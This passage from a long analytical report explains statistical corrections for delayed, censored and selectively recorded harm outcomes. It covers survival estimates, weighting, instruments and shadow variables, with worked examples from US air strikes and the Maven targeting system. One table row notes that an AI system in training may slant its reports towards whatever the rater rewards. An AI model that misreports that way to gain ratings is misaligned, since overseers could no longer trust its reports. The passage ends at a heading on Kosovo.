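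Later wars may be even harder to study. Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus. If "almost all" means 99%, only 135 strikes without Maven remain for comparison, and they may well have been unusual in other ways. In 2025, Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm for its strikes in Somalia, according to DeCamp (2026) in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*.

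## Correcting for outcomes that arrive late or are lost for known reasons

The observation probability is easiest to estimate when outcomes are missing for a recorded reason unrelated to the harm. The most common such reason is delay. An injured person may die weeks later, and a family may need months to reach anyone who takes reports.

Suppose 40% of harmful cases come to light within 7 days, 80% within 30 days and all within 90 days. A system with a true harm rate of 10% has taken 700 actions, most of them recently.

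| Age of actions | Actions | Harmful | Share visible by now | Harms on record | Record ÷ share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 100 | 10 | 100% | 10 | 10 |
| 30 days | 200 | 20 | 80% | 16 | 20 |
| 7 days | 400 | 40 | 40% | 16 | 40 |
| Total | 700 | 70 | | 42 | 70 |

The record shows 42 harms in 700 actions, or 6%. Dividing each group's count by the share of harms that should be visible at that group's age adds the missing 28 harms and raises the rate to 10%.

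Statisticians call an outcome right-censored if observation ends before it appears. If an action is a week old and has no recorded harm, the analyst knows only that no harm had appeared by day 7. Recording its harm as zero assumes that none will appear later.

Using only the 100 oldest actions gives an unbiased estimate, but its standard error is 3 percentage points instead of 1.6, and it describes what the system was doing three months ago. Using only cases with a known outcome is worse, because a harmful case closes as soon as the harm surfaces, while a harmless one stays open for 90 days. The known outcomes here are the 42 harms and the 90 oldest harmless actions, so the harm rate appears to be 42/132, or 32%. *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks* (Lipsitch, Donnelly and colleagues, 2015) lists using only known outcomes among the methods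 epidemiologists use to estimate what share of patients die, and warns that it is biased if severity affects which outcomes become known.

### Estimating the delay from the same record

In practice, the analyst has to estimate the 40% and 80%. Using the dates of the recorded harms overstates how quickly harms surface, because slow harms from recent actions have not arrived yet and quick ones are overrepresented. Here, 28 of the 42 recorded harms surfaced within a week, which suggests 67% instead of 40%. Correcting with shares estimated this way gives 51 harms, or 7.3%, and recovers less than a third of the shortfall. *Estimates of the severity of coronavirus disease 2019* warns of the same error in a growing epidemic.

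The Kaplan–Meier estimate, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, avoids it. The method divides time since the action into intervals and, for each one, considers only the actions still under observation. The estimated share of actions with no harm by day t is

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … ,

with one factor for each interval up to t. Here n is the number of actions that enter the interval under observation and without recorded harm, and d is the number whose harm surfaces during it. In the example:

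1. In days 0 to 7, harm surfaces in 28 of 700 actions, so 96% remain free of it.
2. The 400 newest actions then drop out. Of the 300 older ones, 12 have already caused harm, which leaves 288. Harm surfaces in 12 of these by day 30, so 95.8% remain.
3. The next 200 drop out, leaving 92. Harm surfaces in 2 of these by day 90, so 97.8% remain.

Multiplying the three gives 90%, so the harm rate is 10%. The standard error is about 1.9 points, slightly more than if the delays had been known in advance.

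The method assumes that actions that drop out of the data at a given age are as likely to cause later harm as those that stay. Here they drop out because they are recent, so the assumption fails if recent actions differ from old ones, as they will whenever retraining has changed the policy. The remedy is a separate estimate for each kind of situation and action. The curve also stops at the age of the oldest action, so a system that has run for 60 days has no data on harm that takes 90 days to appear.

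### Weights for censored outcomes

Separate curves become impractical when situations differ in many ways. Inverse probability of censoring weighting handles this by giving each recorded harm a weight. Let G(s | x, a) be the probability that an action is still under observation s days later, and let Lₖ be the number of days before harm k surfaced. The estimated harm rate by day t is

(1/n) × the sum of 1 / G(Lₖ | xₖ, aₖ) over all recorded harms with Lₖ ≤ t.

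In the example, all 700 actions were under observation for the first week, 300 for the next stretch and 100 for the last. Each of the 28 early harms therefore counts once, each of the next 12 counts 7/3 times and each of the last 2 counts seven times, for a weighted total of 28 + 28 + 14 = 70 harms. This matches the Kaplan–Meier result. *A comparison of Kaplan–Meier-based inverse probability of censoring weighted regression methods* (2024) explains that Kaplan–Meier is a special case of weighting.

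The weights are valid under three conditions. Among cases with the same x and a, when observation stops must be unrelated to when harm would surface. G must stay above zero up to day t. The analyst's estimate of G must also be correct.

The statistician James Robins developed these weights because patients who stopped coming to the clinic differed from the others on important risk factors. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), he treated censoring as one more treatment and asked what would have happened if no one had been censored.

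To estimate the harm of a new policy, an analyst multiplies the censoring weight by the propensity weight π/μ. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes under Censoring* (Kubota, Takahashi and Saito, 2026) combines these weights and adds a doubly robust version, which does not protect against a wrong G.

Their formulas weight the cases in which nothing has happened by day t. When harm is rare, weighting the harms instead gives a much more precise estimate. If each of the 700 actions had an independent one-in-seven chance of being old enough for a 90-day check, Kubota and colleagues' variance formula would give a standard error of about 9 points for weighting the cases without harm, compared with 1.9 points for weighting the harms.

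### Why a growing system looks safer

Suppose a system takes 100 actions a week, 10% of them cause harm, and every harm takes three weeks to surface. The number of actions then grows by 20% a week.

| Week | Actions | Harms reported that week | Apparent harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 1 | 120 | 10 | 8.3% |
| 2 | 144 | 10 | 6.9% |
| 3 | 173 | 10 | 5.8% |
| 4 | 207 | 12 | 5.8% |
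| 5 | 249 | 14 | 5.8% |

The apparent harm rate falls each week for three weeks, then stays at 5.8% as long as the number of actions keeps growing at the same pace. Nishiura, Klinkenberg and colleagues (2009), in *Early Epidemiological Assessment of the Virulence of Emerging Infectious Diseases*, show that steady exponential growth produces a constant shortfall of this kind. If delays follow an exponential distribution with mean T and actions grow at rate r, the apparent rate is the true rate divided by 1 + rT. The apparent rate keeps falling only if growth keeps speeding up, which could happen if planners responded to each lower rate by acting more.

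Cutting back has the opposite effect. If the planners return to 100 actions in week 6, they will receive the 17 harms from week 3, so the apparent rate will jump to 17%. The system will seem to have become three times as dangerous, even though the planners have become more careful.

Nishiura and colleagues checked their correction against the 2003 SARS outbreak in Hong Kong, in which 17.2% of confirmed patients eventually died. Their method, applied to data up to March 27, gave 18.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.5% to 28.1%. It needed an average time from symptoms to death, which they took from earlier research. For the new influenza of 2009, American data included only two deaths among 399 confirmed cases, too few to estimate the delay. The correction raised the crude estimate from 0.5% to 1.2%, but other assumptions about the delay gave estimates from 0.8% to 4.5%. A newly deployed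 harm model also has too few outcomes to estimate its delays, so its corrected estimates will depend on assumed delays until it has recorded enough outcomes of its own.

The correction matters even when no harm has been recorded. If 400 week-old actions have no recorded harm, and only 40% of harm is recorded within a week, they provide about as much evidence as 160 fully observed actions. The 95% upper limit on the harm rate is then 1.9%, whereas ignoring the delay would give 0.7%.

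### Retraining before all the outcomes are in

Advertisers retrain models on incomplete outcomes every day, because people often buy something days or weeks after they click. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, describe a system for the video company Kwai that rests on the relation

purchase rate after a short wait = purchase rate after a long wait × share of purchases that come early.

The short-wait data alone cannot separate the two factors on the right. A 4% rate after a week could mean a final rate of 10%, with 40% of the outcomes arriving within the week, or a final rate of 4%, with all of them arriving by then. Li and colleagues therefore learn the delays from purchases that arrive late. They adjust for how many earlier clicks could have produced each purchase, because a change in traffic alters the mix of delays. In a test on live traffic, purchases and other conversions rose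 by 2.1% and revenue by 1.9%, and Kwai adopted the method for all its traffic.

A harm model could use this design, but with caution, because the adjustment weights earlier clicks by the model's own predictions at the time. If those predictions are always off by the same factor, the error cancels out, but a factor that changes between versions of the model will distort the estimated delays.

Developers can also replace the premature zeros with probabilities. In the example, a week-old action with no recorded harm still has a 6.3% chance (6/96) of turning out harmful, and a month-old one has a 2.2% chance (2/92). Adding up these probabilities gives 24 expected harms among the 384 week-old open cases and 4 among the 184 month-old ones, which together match the 28 missing harms.

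*Delay Complexity Dimension* (Gaikwad, 2026) analyses training on probabilities of this kind. If a share q of n labels arrives in time and developers obtain B more labels early for randomly chosen cases, the bound on the model's error shrinks roughly as it would with nq + B complete labels. With 10,000 actions and 5% of labels on time, 500 random early checks would double the useful data. The result assumes that the correct probabilities are already known, and Gaikwad leaves open how to estimate them from censored data.

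Researchers have also studied delay in bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options and sees results only for its choices. Gaikwad cites work by Joulani and colleagues showing that if the options' average results stay stable, delay adds only a fixed amount to the learner's total loss. This is reassuring for an advertiser, but in a harm model the added loss is the people hurt by actions the system took before the first reports arrived.

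### Equipment failure

Analysts can correct for a random equipment fault in the same way as for a delay. Suppose drones and jets each carry out 500 strikes, and 4% of the drone strikes and 16% of the jet strikes harm civilians. The recorder fails on 10% of drone strikes and 50% of jet strikes. Assume for simplicity that the surviving footage shows any harm the recorded strikes caused. Analysts then see 18 harmful strikes in 450 drone videos and 40 in 250 jet videos, an overall rate of 8.3%. Dividing each count by the share of strikes recorded (18 by 0.9 and 40 by 0.5) gives 20 and 80 harmful strikes, which is the true rate of 10% across all 1,000 strikes.

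This works only if, for a given type of aircraft, harmful and harmless strikes are equally likely to lose their footage. Suppose that jet footage is missing for 50% of harmless strikes and 75% of harmful ones. The analysts now have 230 jet videos, 20 of which show harm, so they estimate a rate of 8.7%, about half the true 16%. The overall failure rate for jet footage has risen only from 50% to 54%, which is unlikely to worry anyone monitoring the equipment.

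The link can arise without dishonesty, since smoke from a secondary explosion can hide the scene of an unusually deadly strike. It can also involve dishonesty. An analyst who captured strike imagery told The New York Times that superior officers would often "tell the cameras to look somewhere else" when they knew they had hit a bad target. Footage lost that way should not be grouped with footage lost to a broken recorder.

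Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* that whether recorded facts explain the missing outcomes cannot be determined from the incomplete data alone. An auditor therefore needs other evidence, such as maintenance records or the fault rate on flights that made no attack.

Outside allegations offer another test of whether footage is lost at random. If outsiders report half of the harmful jet strikes and make no false reports, footage will be missing for 75% of the reported strikes but only 52% of the rest. A random fault would not produce this gap, which is nearly three standard errors with 40 reported strikes.

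### What to log

All these corrections depend on facts that someone has to write down at the time.

| Entry | What the analyst uses it for |
|---|---|
| Dates of the action, the harm and each report | Estimating the delay |
| Time of the last check | Telling "no harm by day 7" from "no harm by day 90" |
| Reason for no observation, chosen from a fixed list | Separating broken equipment from a decision not to look |
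| Evidence for that reason, such as a repair record | Testing whether the fault was real |
| Who looked, by what method, and who decided to look | Judging whether the harm or the forecast affected the decision |
| The old value whenever someone changes an entry | Reconstructing what the record showed on any earlier date |

The last entry is easy to forget. A clerk who replaces a zero with a one when a late report arrives makes the total more accurate but erases the information about the delay.

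The American files from Iraq and Syria fall well short of this. The New York Times found that the forms had no specific boxes for the factors behind a fatal error. The few fields for causes or lessons were mostly empty or redacted, and some records had only partly reached the shared databases.

### Whether air strikes allow these corrections

The delays in these wars can last years. In January 2017, a strike in the Zerai neighbourhood of Mosul killed 16 civilians. Planners had expected no casualties, and assessors rejected the claim of civilian deaths after reviewing 1 minute and 22 seconds of footage. The Pentagon acknowledged the deaths in September 2020, after years of follow-up by The New York Times. A database with a 90-day cutoff would have kept the strike recorded as harmless.

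Such footage is right-censored after 82 seconds. Rescuers often waited before approaching a bombed site because they feared a second strike, so the share of harm to people under rubble that is visible by then may be close to zero. Dividing by a share that small won't give a usable estimate, and the only practical remedy is to observe the site for longer.

Military investigators seldom visited the sites. The Intercept (2020) reports a study of 228 official American casualty investigations in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria from 2002 to 2015, only 16% of which included a site inspection. If investigators had chosen those sites at random, about 36 visits would have been enough for a rough estimate. The later files from Iraq and Syria show one visit in 1,311 assessments, to the building in al-Jadidah. Weighting its 105 deaths by 1,311 would imply about 138,000 deaths. That figure is absurd because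 the weighting is valid only for a site chosen at random, and the military chose this one because so many people had died there.

Correcting for delay is feasible if someone reopens cases on a fixed schedule, say after 30 days, 90 days and a year, whether or not anyone has complained. Even a few years of these checks would show how quickly harm surfaces in each setting. The US military is unlikely to run them because it has lost many of the staff who would do so. The DoW Inspector General warns that the department may fail to comply with its own civilian harm policy, which federal law requires.

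Even good follow-up finds only harm that eventually comes to light. If 20% of strikes on buildings harm civilians but four-fifths of that harm never surfaces, the Kaplan–Meier curve will level off at 4% and look complete. When a strike kills everyone in a house and no investigator or neighbour can ever reach it, the observation probability is zero, so no weighting can recover those deaths.

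## Correcting when harm itself affects whether it is seen

The corrections for delay and equipment failure work only if, among similar cases, harmful and harmless ones are equally likely to go unrecorded. A collapsing building breaks this condition because it kills people and hides their bodies.

Suppose a log contains 1,000 actions with identical recorded details. Investigators checked 100 of them and found harm in 30. At least two different worlds could have produced this log:

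| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 100 | 500 |
| Share of harmful actions checked | 30% | 6% |
| Share of harmless actions checked | 7.8% | 14% |
| Checked, harm found | 30 | 30 |
| Checked, no harm found | 70 | 70 |
| Not checked | 900 | 900 |

The true harm rate is 10% in one world and 50% in the other, but the logs are identical. Any number of harmful actions from 30 to 930 fits the log, because each of the 900 unchecked actions could be harmful or harmless. A log ten times as long would multiply every count by ten and leave the same range of possible harm rates, from 3% to 93%. Recording more details about each situation helps only if they explain why people checked some actions and not others. If the database has zeros for unchecked actions and no separate column for checks, the 70 clean checks can't be distinguished from the unchecked actions, and the range widens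 to 3% to 100%.

Any method that produces a single harm rate from such a log needs an assumption from outside the log. An analyst can instead work with the whole range of possible rates, as a later section explains. The methods below make different assumptions, all of which are hard to justify for air-strike records.

### Assuming a shape for the hidden cases

The economist James Heckman developed the classic selection model in the 1970s, for problems such as estimating what people without paid jobs would earn if they worked. Applied to harm, the model has two parts:

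- harm score = m + e
- someone checks the case if c + u > 0

Here m is the average harm, c sets how often people check, and e and u stand for everything unrecorded that affects the harm and the check. Heckman's model assumes that e and u follow a joint normal distribution, the two-variable version of the bell curve. If their correlation is ρ and the standard deviation of e is σ, the average score among checked cases is

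m + ρσ × λ(c), where λ(c) = φ(c) / Φ(c).

Φ(c) is the share of cases checked, and φ(c) is the height of the bell curve at c. The factor λ grows as checks become rarer, from 0.64 when people check 60% of cases to 1.40 when they check 20%.

Suppose the true average harm score is 10, with a standard deviation of 4, and worse harm is harder to see, so ρ is −0.5. Two inspection teams receive cases by lottery. The first checks 60% of its cases and finds an average of 8.71, while the second checks 20% and finds 7.20. The analyst now has two equations:

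- m + 0.64 × ρσ = 8.71
- m + 1.40 × ρσ = 7.20

Solving them gives ρσ = −2 and m = 10. Statisticians call the team an instrument, a recorded quantity that changes the chance of observation but is related to the harm only through the recorded details.

This answer still depends on assuming a bell curve, and the assumption matters far more when checks are rare. An analyst who assumed instead that the shortfall is proportional to the share of unchecked cases would get 10.2 from the same two averages, which is close enough. But if the teams checked only 10% and 2% of cases, they would find averages of 6.49 and 5.16. The analyst would then get 10 by assuming a bell curve and 21.5 by using the proportional rule, and couldn't use the log to tell which estimate was better.

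The American files from Iraq and Syria contain only one site visit, so a selection model of site visits would rest almost entirely on assumptions. The bell curve also describes deaths per strike poorly, because most strikes on record killed no civilians and one killed 105.

Instruments are hard to find in these records too. Cloud affects whether cameras can film the aftermath, but it probably also affects the harm, because it blocks the cameras before the strike as well, as at al-Jadidah. The fuel a surveillance aircraft has left after a strike might be a better instrument, as long as planners don't keep aircraft in place longer where they expect casualties.

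### Comparing lenient and strict decision makers

Some bail judges release far more defendants than others. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses this variation to compare a model with human judges, through a method called contraction. Contraction requires that courts assign defendants to judges at random or nearly so.

Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each hear 1,000 cases. The strict judge releases 700 defendants, 77 of whom fail to return. The lenient judge releases 900. The analyst ranks those 900 by the model's predicted risk and pretends to detain the riskiest 200, which leaves 700 released, as many as the strict judge released. The outcomes of all 700 are known because the lenient judge released them. If 56 of them failed to return, the model appears to do better than the strict judge, with 56 failures per 1,000 cases compared with 77.

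The method still works when judges notice things that are missing from the file. But in this example it can't evaluate a policy that releases 95% of defendants, because the lenient judge released only 90%. The model also benefits from the lenient judge's decisions. That judge detained 100 people, perhaps after seeing them behave threateningly in court, and contraction counts the model as detaining them too, whether or not it would have.

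*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) reports that researchers have used contraction to show that algorithms can outperform some judges in reducing reoffending. Others have applied the idea to decisions about detaining immigrants.

For air strikes, the equivalent of a lenient judge is an officer who approves most proposed strikes. But officers cover particular sectors and shifts, so they don't receive strikes at random. More seriously, approving a strike does not reveal whom it killed, whereas a court finds out whether a released defendant comes back. At the rates given earlier, 20% of strikes on buildings and 5% of strikes in the open cause harm, but the recorded rate is 4% for both. Holding back 200 building strikes would prevent 40 harmful strikes, and holding back 200 in the open would prevent 10, but contraction would estimate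 8 in each case.

### Trusting experts where they all agree

Some cases never have observed outcomes because every expert makes the same decision about them. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release, so even lenient judges provide no data on what happens after release. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, propose using this agreement as evidence. They train a model to predict the experts' decisions, which are recorded for every case. If the predicted chance of observing an outcome is below a small limit, such as 5%, they add the case to the training data with the outcome the experts evidently expected.

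They tried this on 83,311 referrals to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. The outcome was whether the authorities placed the child outside the home within two years. On the real data, the extra labels made no difference to overall accuracy, largely because workers rejected few calls with near certainty. The researchers then altered the labels so that workers confidently, and correctly, rejected many more calls. A model trained only on investigated calls did badly on the rejected ones, and testing it only on investigated calls did not reveal the failure.

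Using the altered data means assuming that the experts are right, which is the point in doubt. In a later paper, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that experts may agree because they share errors or biases, and that observed data alone generally cannot show whether they do. The researchers suggest comparing how the experts treat different demographic groups, but do not regard this as conclusive.

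Military assessors have often agreed that a strike on a building harmed nobody when the video showed no casualties, although the Afghan study suggests that video misses most casualties. Using the assessors' agreement to fill in missing labels would therefore record zero harm in the cases where that label is least reliable.

### Treating the decision maker as an instrument

Chen and colleagues work out what variation among decision makers can identify. Suppose two offices decide which actions to investigate. Four conditions make the office a usable instrument:

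- Relevance: the offices investigate similar cases at different rates.
- Independence: among cases with the same recorded details, the office that gets a case has nothing to do with its unrecorded risk.
- Exclusion: the office affects the recorded outcome only by deciding whether to investigate.
- Overlap: every case has some chance of an investigation, even given the facts that nobody wrote down.

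Random assignment takes care of independence. But Chen and colleagues show that even all four conditions do not fix the harm rate. The analyst also has to assume that the gap between the offices' investigation rates is unrelated to harm. If it is, the additional cases that the more active office investigates are a fair sample, and

harm rate = (difference in the share of cases with harm found) / (difference in the share of cases investigated).

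For more than two decision makers, the formula becomes Cov(OY, Z | x) / Cov(O, Z | x), where Z is the number assigned to each decision maker and Cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together.

Suppose the true harm rate is 20%, and Office A investigates 20% of harmful cases and 10% of harmless ones. Office B is more active, in one of two ways:

| | B adds 40 points to both rates | B triples both rates |
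|---|---|---|
| A: investigated / harm found | 12% / 4% | 12% / 4% |
| B: investigated / harm found | 52% / 12% | 36% / 12% |
| Formula | 8 / 40 = 20% | 8 / 24 = 33% |

Adding the same number of points to both rates satisfies the assumption, so the formula gives the right answer. Tripling both rates violates it, because the gap is then 40 points for harmful cases and 20 for harmless ones. The resulting estimate of 33% is far too high, even though all four conditions hold. Each office also finds harm in 33% of the cases it investigates, so the wrong estimate appears to have independent support.

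Chen and colleagues call the additional assumption very strong and often implausible. They tested their method on 10,459 home loans with known outcomes, using ten simulated loan officers to hide some of the outcomes. A version of the method that works with a range of possible default rates predicted more accurately than the exact formula, even when they generated the data so that the formula's assumption held. They suggest this is because the ratio is hard to estimate.

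In Iraq and Syria, the unit that had carried out a strike often investigated the resulting claim. A careless unit might both harm more people and investigate less thoroughly, which would break the independence condition. The overlap condition also fails for people whose remains nobody could reach. A military that wanted to use this method could randomly assign claims to investigators from outside the unit.

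### When one model replaces many people

If the two offices investigate at the same rate, the formula divides by zero, and its estimates become too imprecise to be useful well before the rates are equal. With 1,000 cases per office, the standard error is about 3 percentage points when the investigation rates differ by 40 points, and about 75 percentage points when they differ by 1 point.

An organization that replaces many human decision makers with one model therefore loses the variation on which these methods depend. Every case with the same recorded details gets the same decision, so there is no lenient judge or more active office to compare against. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, reaches a similar conclusion from a formal model of decisions such as screening résumés. In this model, noisy (inconsistent) human decisions act as accidental experiments.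 An algorithm trained on them can remove human biases if the decisions are noisy enough. Otherwise, it copies the biases or makes them worse.

Most of this research, including D'Amour's *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025), covers the period before a model replaces human decision-makers, when developers have to judge it using records of human decisions. After that, new records come from the model's decisions, so they no longer let developers compare similar cases that people decided differently. Developers who expect to need such comparisons should keep the old records, including who decided each case, and add some random variation to the model's decisions where this is safe.

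### Groups checked unequally

Hospitals often record untested patients as healthy. If doctors test one group less than another, a model trained on these records will underestimate illness in the less-tested group, and may then recommend even fewer tests for it. Chang and Wiens (2024) call this problem disparate censorship and study it in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*.

If the record shows which patients doctors tested, and testing is random within each group, an analyst can divide each group's diagnoses by its number of tests, as in the earlier example of inspectors who checked more open sites than buildings. This division becomes unstable when cases differ in many ways and some have little chance of a check. Chang and Wiens use a gradual procedure instead:

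1. Train one model to predict harm, using only checked cases, and another to predict the chance of a check.
2. Keep the known outcomes of the checked cases, and give each unchecked case the first model's predicted probability of harm.
3. Refit the first model to these labels. Add a penalty when predicted harm multiplied by the chance of a check disagrees with the record.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the predictions settle.

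The penalty lowers predicted harm for an unchecked case most when a check was likely. Ordinary training tends to predict more harm for groups that doctors test more, and the penalty offsets this.

In one set of simulations, doctors tested 25% of patients, and tested the healthier group twice as often as the other. The median AUC was 0.787 for the new method and 0.657 for a model that treated untested patients as healthy. Discarding the untested patients did better than both, at 0.815. But the new method was the fairest between groups and performed best in the worst simulation, with an AUC of 0.768, compared with 0.623 for discarding untested patients.

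Chang and Wiens also tested their method on records of 5,301 hospital patients, after hiding some of the sepsis diagnoses. It reached a median AUC of 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on the true diagnoses. Both are only modestly better than guessing, which gives 0.5.

These tests measure how well a model ranks patients, but a harm model must also give accurate probabilities, which the procedure doesn't ensure. For example, if 100 identical buildings have a true harm rate of 20%, and investigators check 20 and find harm in 4, the procedure settles at an estimate of about 29% because the penalty makes each confirmed harm count twice. Developers would have to recalibrate its estimates.

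The method also assumes that the recorded details are enough to predict harm, and that group membership affects only the chance of a check. If so, the data are missing at random in Rubin's sense. The method can correct for uneven checking and false zeros, but not for a record that omits people because they died under a roof. Like the other methods, it needs a column showing which cases someone checked, which the military's press releases did not reliably provide. Chang and Wiens note that the method cannot learn anything where the chance of a check is zero.

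### Inferring harm from a later signal

Harm that nobody records may still leave a trace elsewhere. If a strike injures people, for example, the nearest hospital may fill up. Such a trace can serve as a shadow variable, the device that Chu and colleagues used for refused loans. Two conditions define it:

- Relevance: the signal is related to the harm.
- Exclusion: among cases with the same recorded details and the same true harm, the signal is unrelated to whether anyone recorded the outcome.

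An instrument shifts the chance of observation and has no link of its own to the harm. A shadow variable has the opposite properties.

Suppose a system takes 1,000 actions of the same kind, and 125 of them harm someone. Investigators check only 20 of the harmful actions and 400 of the harmless ones, so harm appears in 4.8% of the checked cases. Hospital records cover all 1,000 actions:

| | Actions | Followed by a hospital surge |
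|---|---|---|
| Checked, harmful | 20 | 14 (70%) |
| Checked, harmless | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| Not checked | 580 | 121 |
| Total | 1,000 | 175 (17.5%) |

By the exclusion condition, the surge rates of 70% and 10% also hold for the unchecked actions. If h is the true harm rate, then

0.7h + 0.1(1 − h) = 0.175,

so h = 0.075 / 0.6 = 12.5%. The analyst never has to estimate how likely anyone was to notice harm. The price is precision, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points instead of the 1 point that complete outcomes would give.

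Wei and colleagues reach the same answer through a bridge function, which converts the signal into an amount of harm that is correct on average. Let b₁ be its value after a surge and b₀ its value otherwise. It has to average 1 for harmful actions and 0 for harmless ones:

- 0.7b₁ + 0.3b₀ = 1
- 0.1b₁ + 0.9b₀ = 0

The solution is b₁ = 1.5 and b₀ = −1/6. A negative value is impossible for a single action, but the errors cancel out across many actions. Among the 580 unchecked actions, 121 have a surge and 459 do not, so the estimated number of harmful ones is 121 × 1.5 − 459 / 6 = 105. Adding the 20 that investigators found gives 125.

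### Long sequences with hidden outcomes

Wei and colleagues' method handles sequences of decisions, such as a patient's treatment over several days. Their signal is the patient's next recorded condition, which hospitals usually have even when the outcome of interest is missing. An analyst uses the recorded outcomes to learn a bridge function for each step, fills in the missing outcomes with it, and then works backwards from the last step to estimate the value of the target policy. The policy may depend on which outcomes are missing, for instance by choosing a milder treatment when the last result is missing.

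The method rests on these main assumptions:

- Given the current situation, action and outcome, whether someone records the outcome is unrelated to anything that happens later.
- Every possible outcome has some chance of being recorded.
- The signal is rich enough to distinguish the possible outcomes. A surge that either happens or doesn't can separate harm from no harm, but generally not death from injury and from no harm.
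- The target policy does not differ too much from the logging policy, and differs less at later steps.

In simulations with 20% to 80% of outcomes missing, the method had smaller errors than four alternatives at every sample size. Ordinary imputation, which predicts missing outcomes from the recorded ones, did especially badly on long sequences because each step's errors carried over into the next. At 32 steps, its mean squared error exceeded 100 million even with only 20% of outcomes missing. When outcomes followed a simpler, roughly linear pattern and 80% were missing, two of the alternatives did about as well as the method.

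Wei and colleagues also used records of 13,943 intensive-care patients with sepsis, each followed for ten four-hour periods. The outcome at each step was the improvement in a standard score of organ failure. All of these outcomes were known, so the researchers hid some, mostly those of patients who were getting worse, and compared the results with an estimate from the complete data:

| Share of outcomes hidden | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
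|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate from complete data | 2.94 | 2.81 | 2.46 | 2.32 |
| Error of bridge method | 0.05 | 0.58 | 1.35 | 2.66 |
| Error of weighting | 1.20 | 2.77 | 4.64 | 9.59 |
| Error when ignoring the gaps | 1.59 | 3.00 | 4.87 | 9.44 |
| Error of ordinary imputation | 3.27 | 6.74 | 10.71 | 17.70 |

All the errors make the treatment policy look better than it is. The complete-data estimate changes because the policy gives lower doses after a missing outcome. The bridge method is clearly the best of the four, but when 80% of outcomes are hidden, its estimate of the improvement is still more than twice the correct value.

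This test was also easy because each patient's recorded condition includes the organ-failure score, and the hidden outcome is the change in that score. Subtracting one recorded score from the next would nearly reveal the outcome. Few harm models will have such an informative signal. The researchers also chose the rule for hiding outcomes, which guaranteed that the exclusion condition held, and that condition is the most doubtful one in practice.

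The weighting method in the table is adapted from Wang and colleagues, who designed it for patients who drop out and never return. The next condition is then missing along with the outcome, so it cannot serve as the signal. An analyst has to find a separate shadow variable, use it to estimate each patient's chance of dropping out, and give more weight to patients who stayed when similar patients left. The comparison in the table is therefore not a fair test of the original method, which also provides confidence intervals.

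Air-strike footage is closer to Wang and colleagues' setting. Conditions at the site also go unrecorded once the surveillance aircraft leaves, so any signal has to come from another source.

### Hospitals in an air war

A hospital signal can go wrong in several ways, starting with the database. Suppose it has zeros for unchecked strikes and no column for checks. In the example of the 1,000 actions, the apparent harmless group then contains 980 cases, 161 of them followed by a surge, so its surge rate is 16.4% instead of 10%. Put into the formula, this gives

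h = (0.175 − 0.164) / (0.7 − 0.164) = 2%,

which is just the recorded rate of 20 in 1,000. The hospital data add nothing once the analyst mistakes unchecked strikes for harmless ones.

The 70% figure may also be too high. If surges follow only 40% of harmful strikes, the equation becomes 0.4h + 0.1(1 − h) = 0.175, and the harm rate is 25%, twice the original estimate. This could easily happen in a war, because hospitals admit the injured and not people who died under the rubble. Suppose half of all harmful strikes leave no survivors, and surges follow these only 10% of the time, as they do harmless strikes. The average for harmful strikes is then 40%. But if neither cameras nor investigators detect the strikes without survivors, the checked cases will still show 70%, and the analyst's estimate will include only the harmful strikes that left survivors.

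Investigators can cause the same error by using hospital surges to decide which strikes to check. If a surge makes them three and a half times as likely to check a harmful strike, a surge rate of 40% among all harmful strikes will look like 70% among those they check.

Strikes can also destroy a district's hospital. If a fifth of the districts lose theirs and no other hospital takes the patients, the overall surge rate falls from 17.5% to 14%, and the estimated harm rate falls from 12.5% to 6.7% even though the war has gotten worse. If half the districts lose their hospitals, the formula gives −2%, which is impossible, so the analyst can at least tell that something is wrong. Dropping those districts from the data avoids this false drop in the estimate, but the fighting there was probably heavier, so the remaining districts will tend to understate the harm.

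A more detailed signal can reveal some of these failures. Suppose that in the checked cases, small surges follow 40% of harmful strikes and 8% of harmless ones, and large surges follow 30% and 2%. If small surges follow 12% of all strikes and large ones 9%, the small surges imply a harm rate of 12.5% and the large ones 25%. The estimates disagree, so at least one assumption must be wrong. However, this test would not detect the error caused by strikes that leave no survivors. If hospitals are as quiet after these strikes as after harmless ones, small and large surges will give the same estimate, and it will be too low.

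## Handling reports from people or systems with something to gain

A harm model can be wrong even when every action has an entry in the database, because the people or systems that supply the entries may gain from a particular answer. They can bias the entries without lying. For example, a pilot who sees smoke over a target will tend to believe that the bomb hit it, and a unit that expects no civilians may stop looking early. The analyst has to work out the probable direction of the errors, which depends on who is reporting.

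| Who reports | What they may gain | Which way reports may lean |
|---|---|---|
| An adversary | Military advantage, public sympathy | Its own losses too low, civilian deaths too high |
| An operator judging its own work | Careers, budgets, permission to carry on | Success too high, harm too low |
| People affected, and outside recorders | Compensation, safety, attention for a cause or a story | Harm too high if claims pay, too low if reporting is dangerous |
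| An AI system in training | Higher ratings | Towards whatever the rater rewards |

The air war over Kosovo in 1999 provides evidence on adversaries, operators and outsiders, because all of them published counts of the same losses.

### Counting tanks in Kosovo

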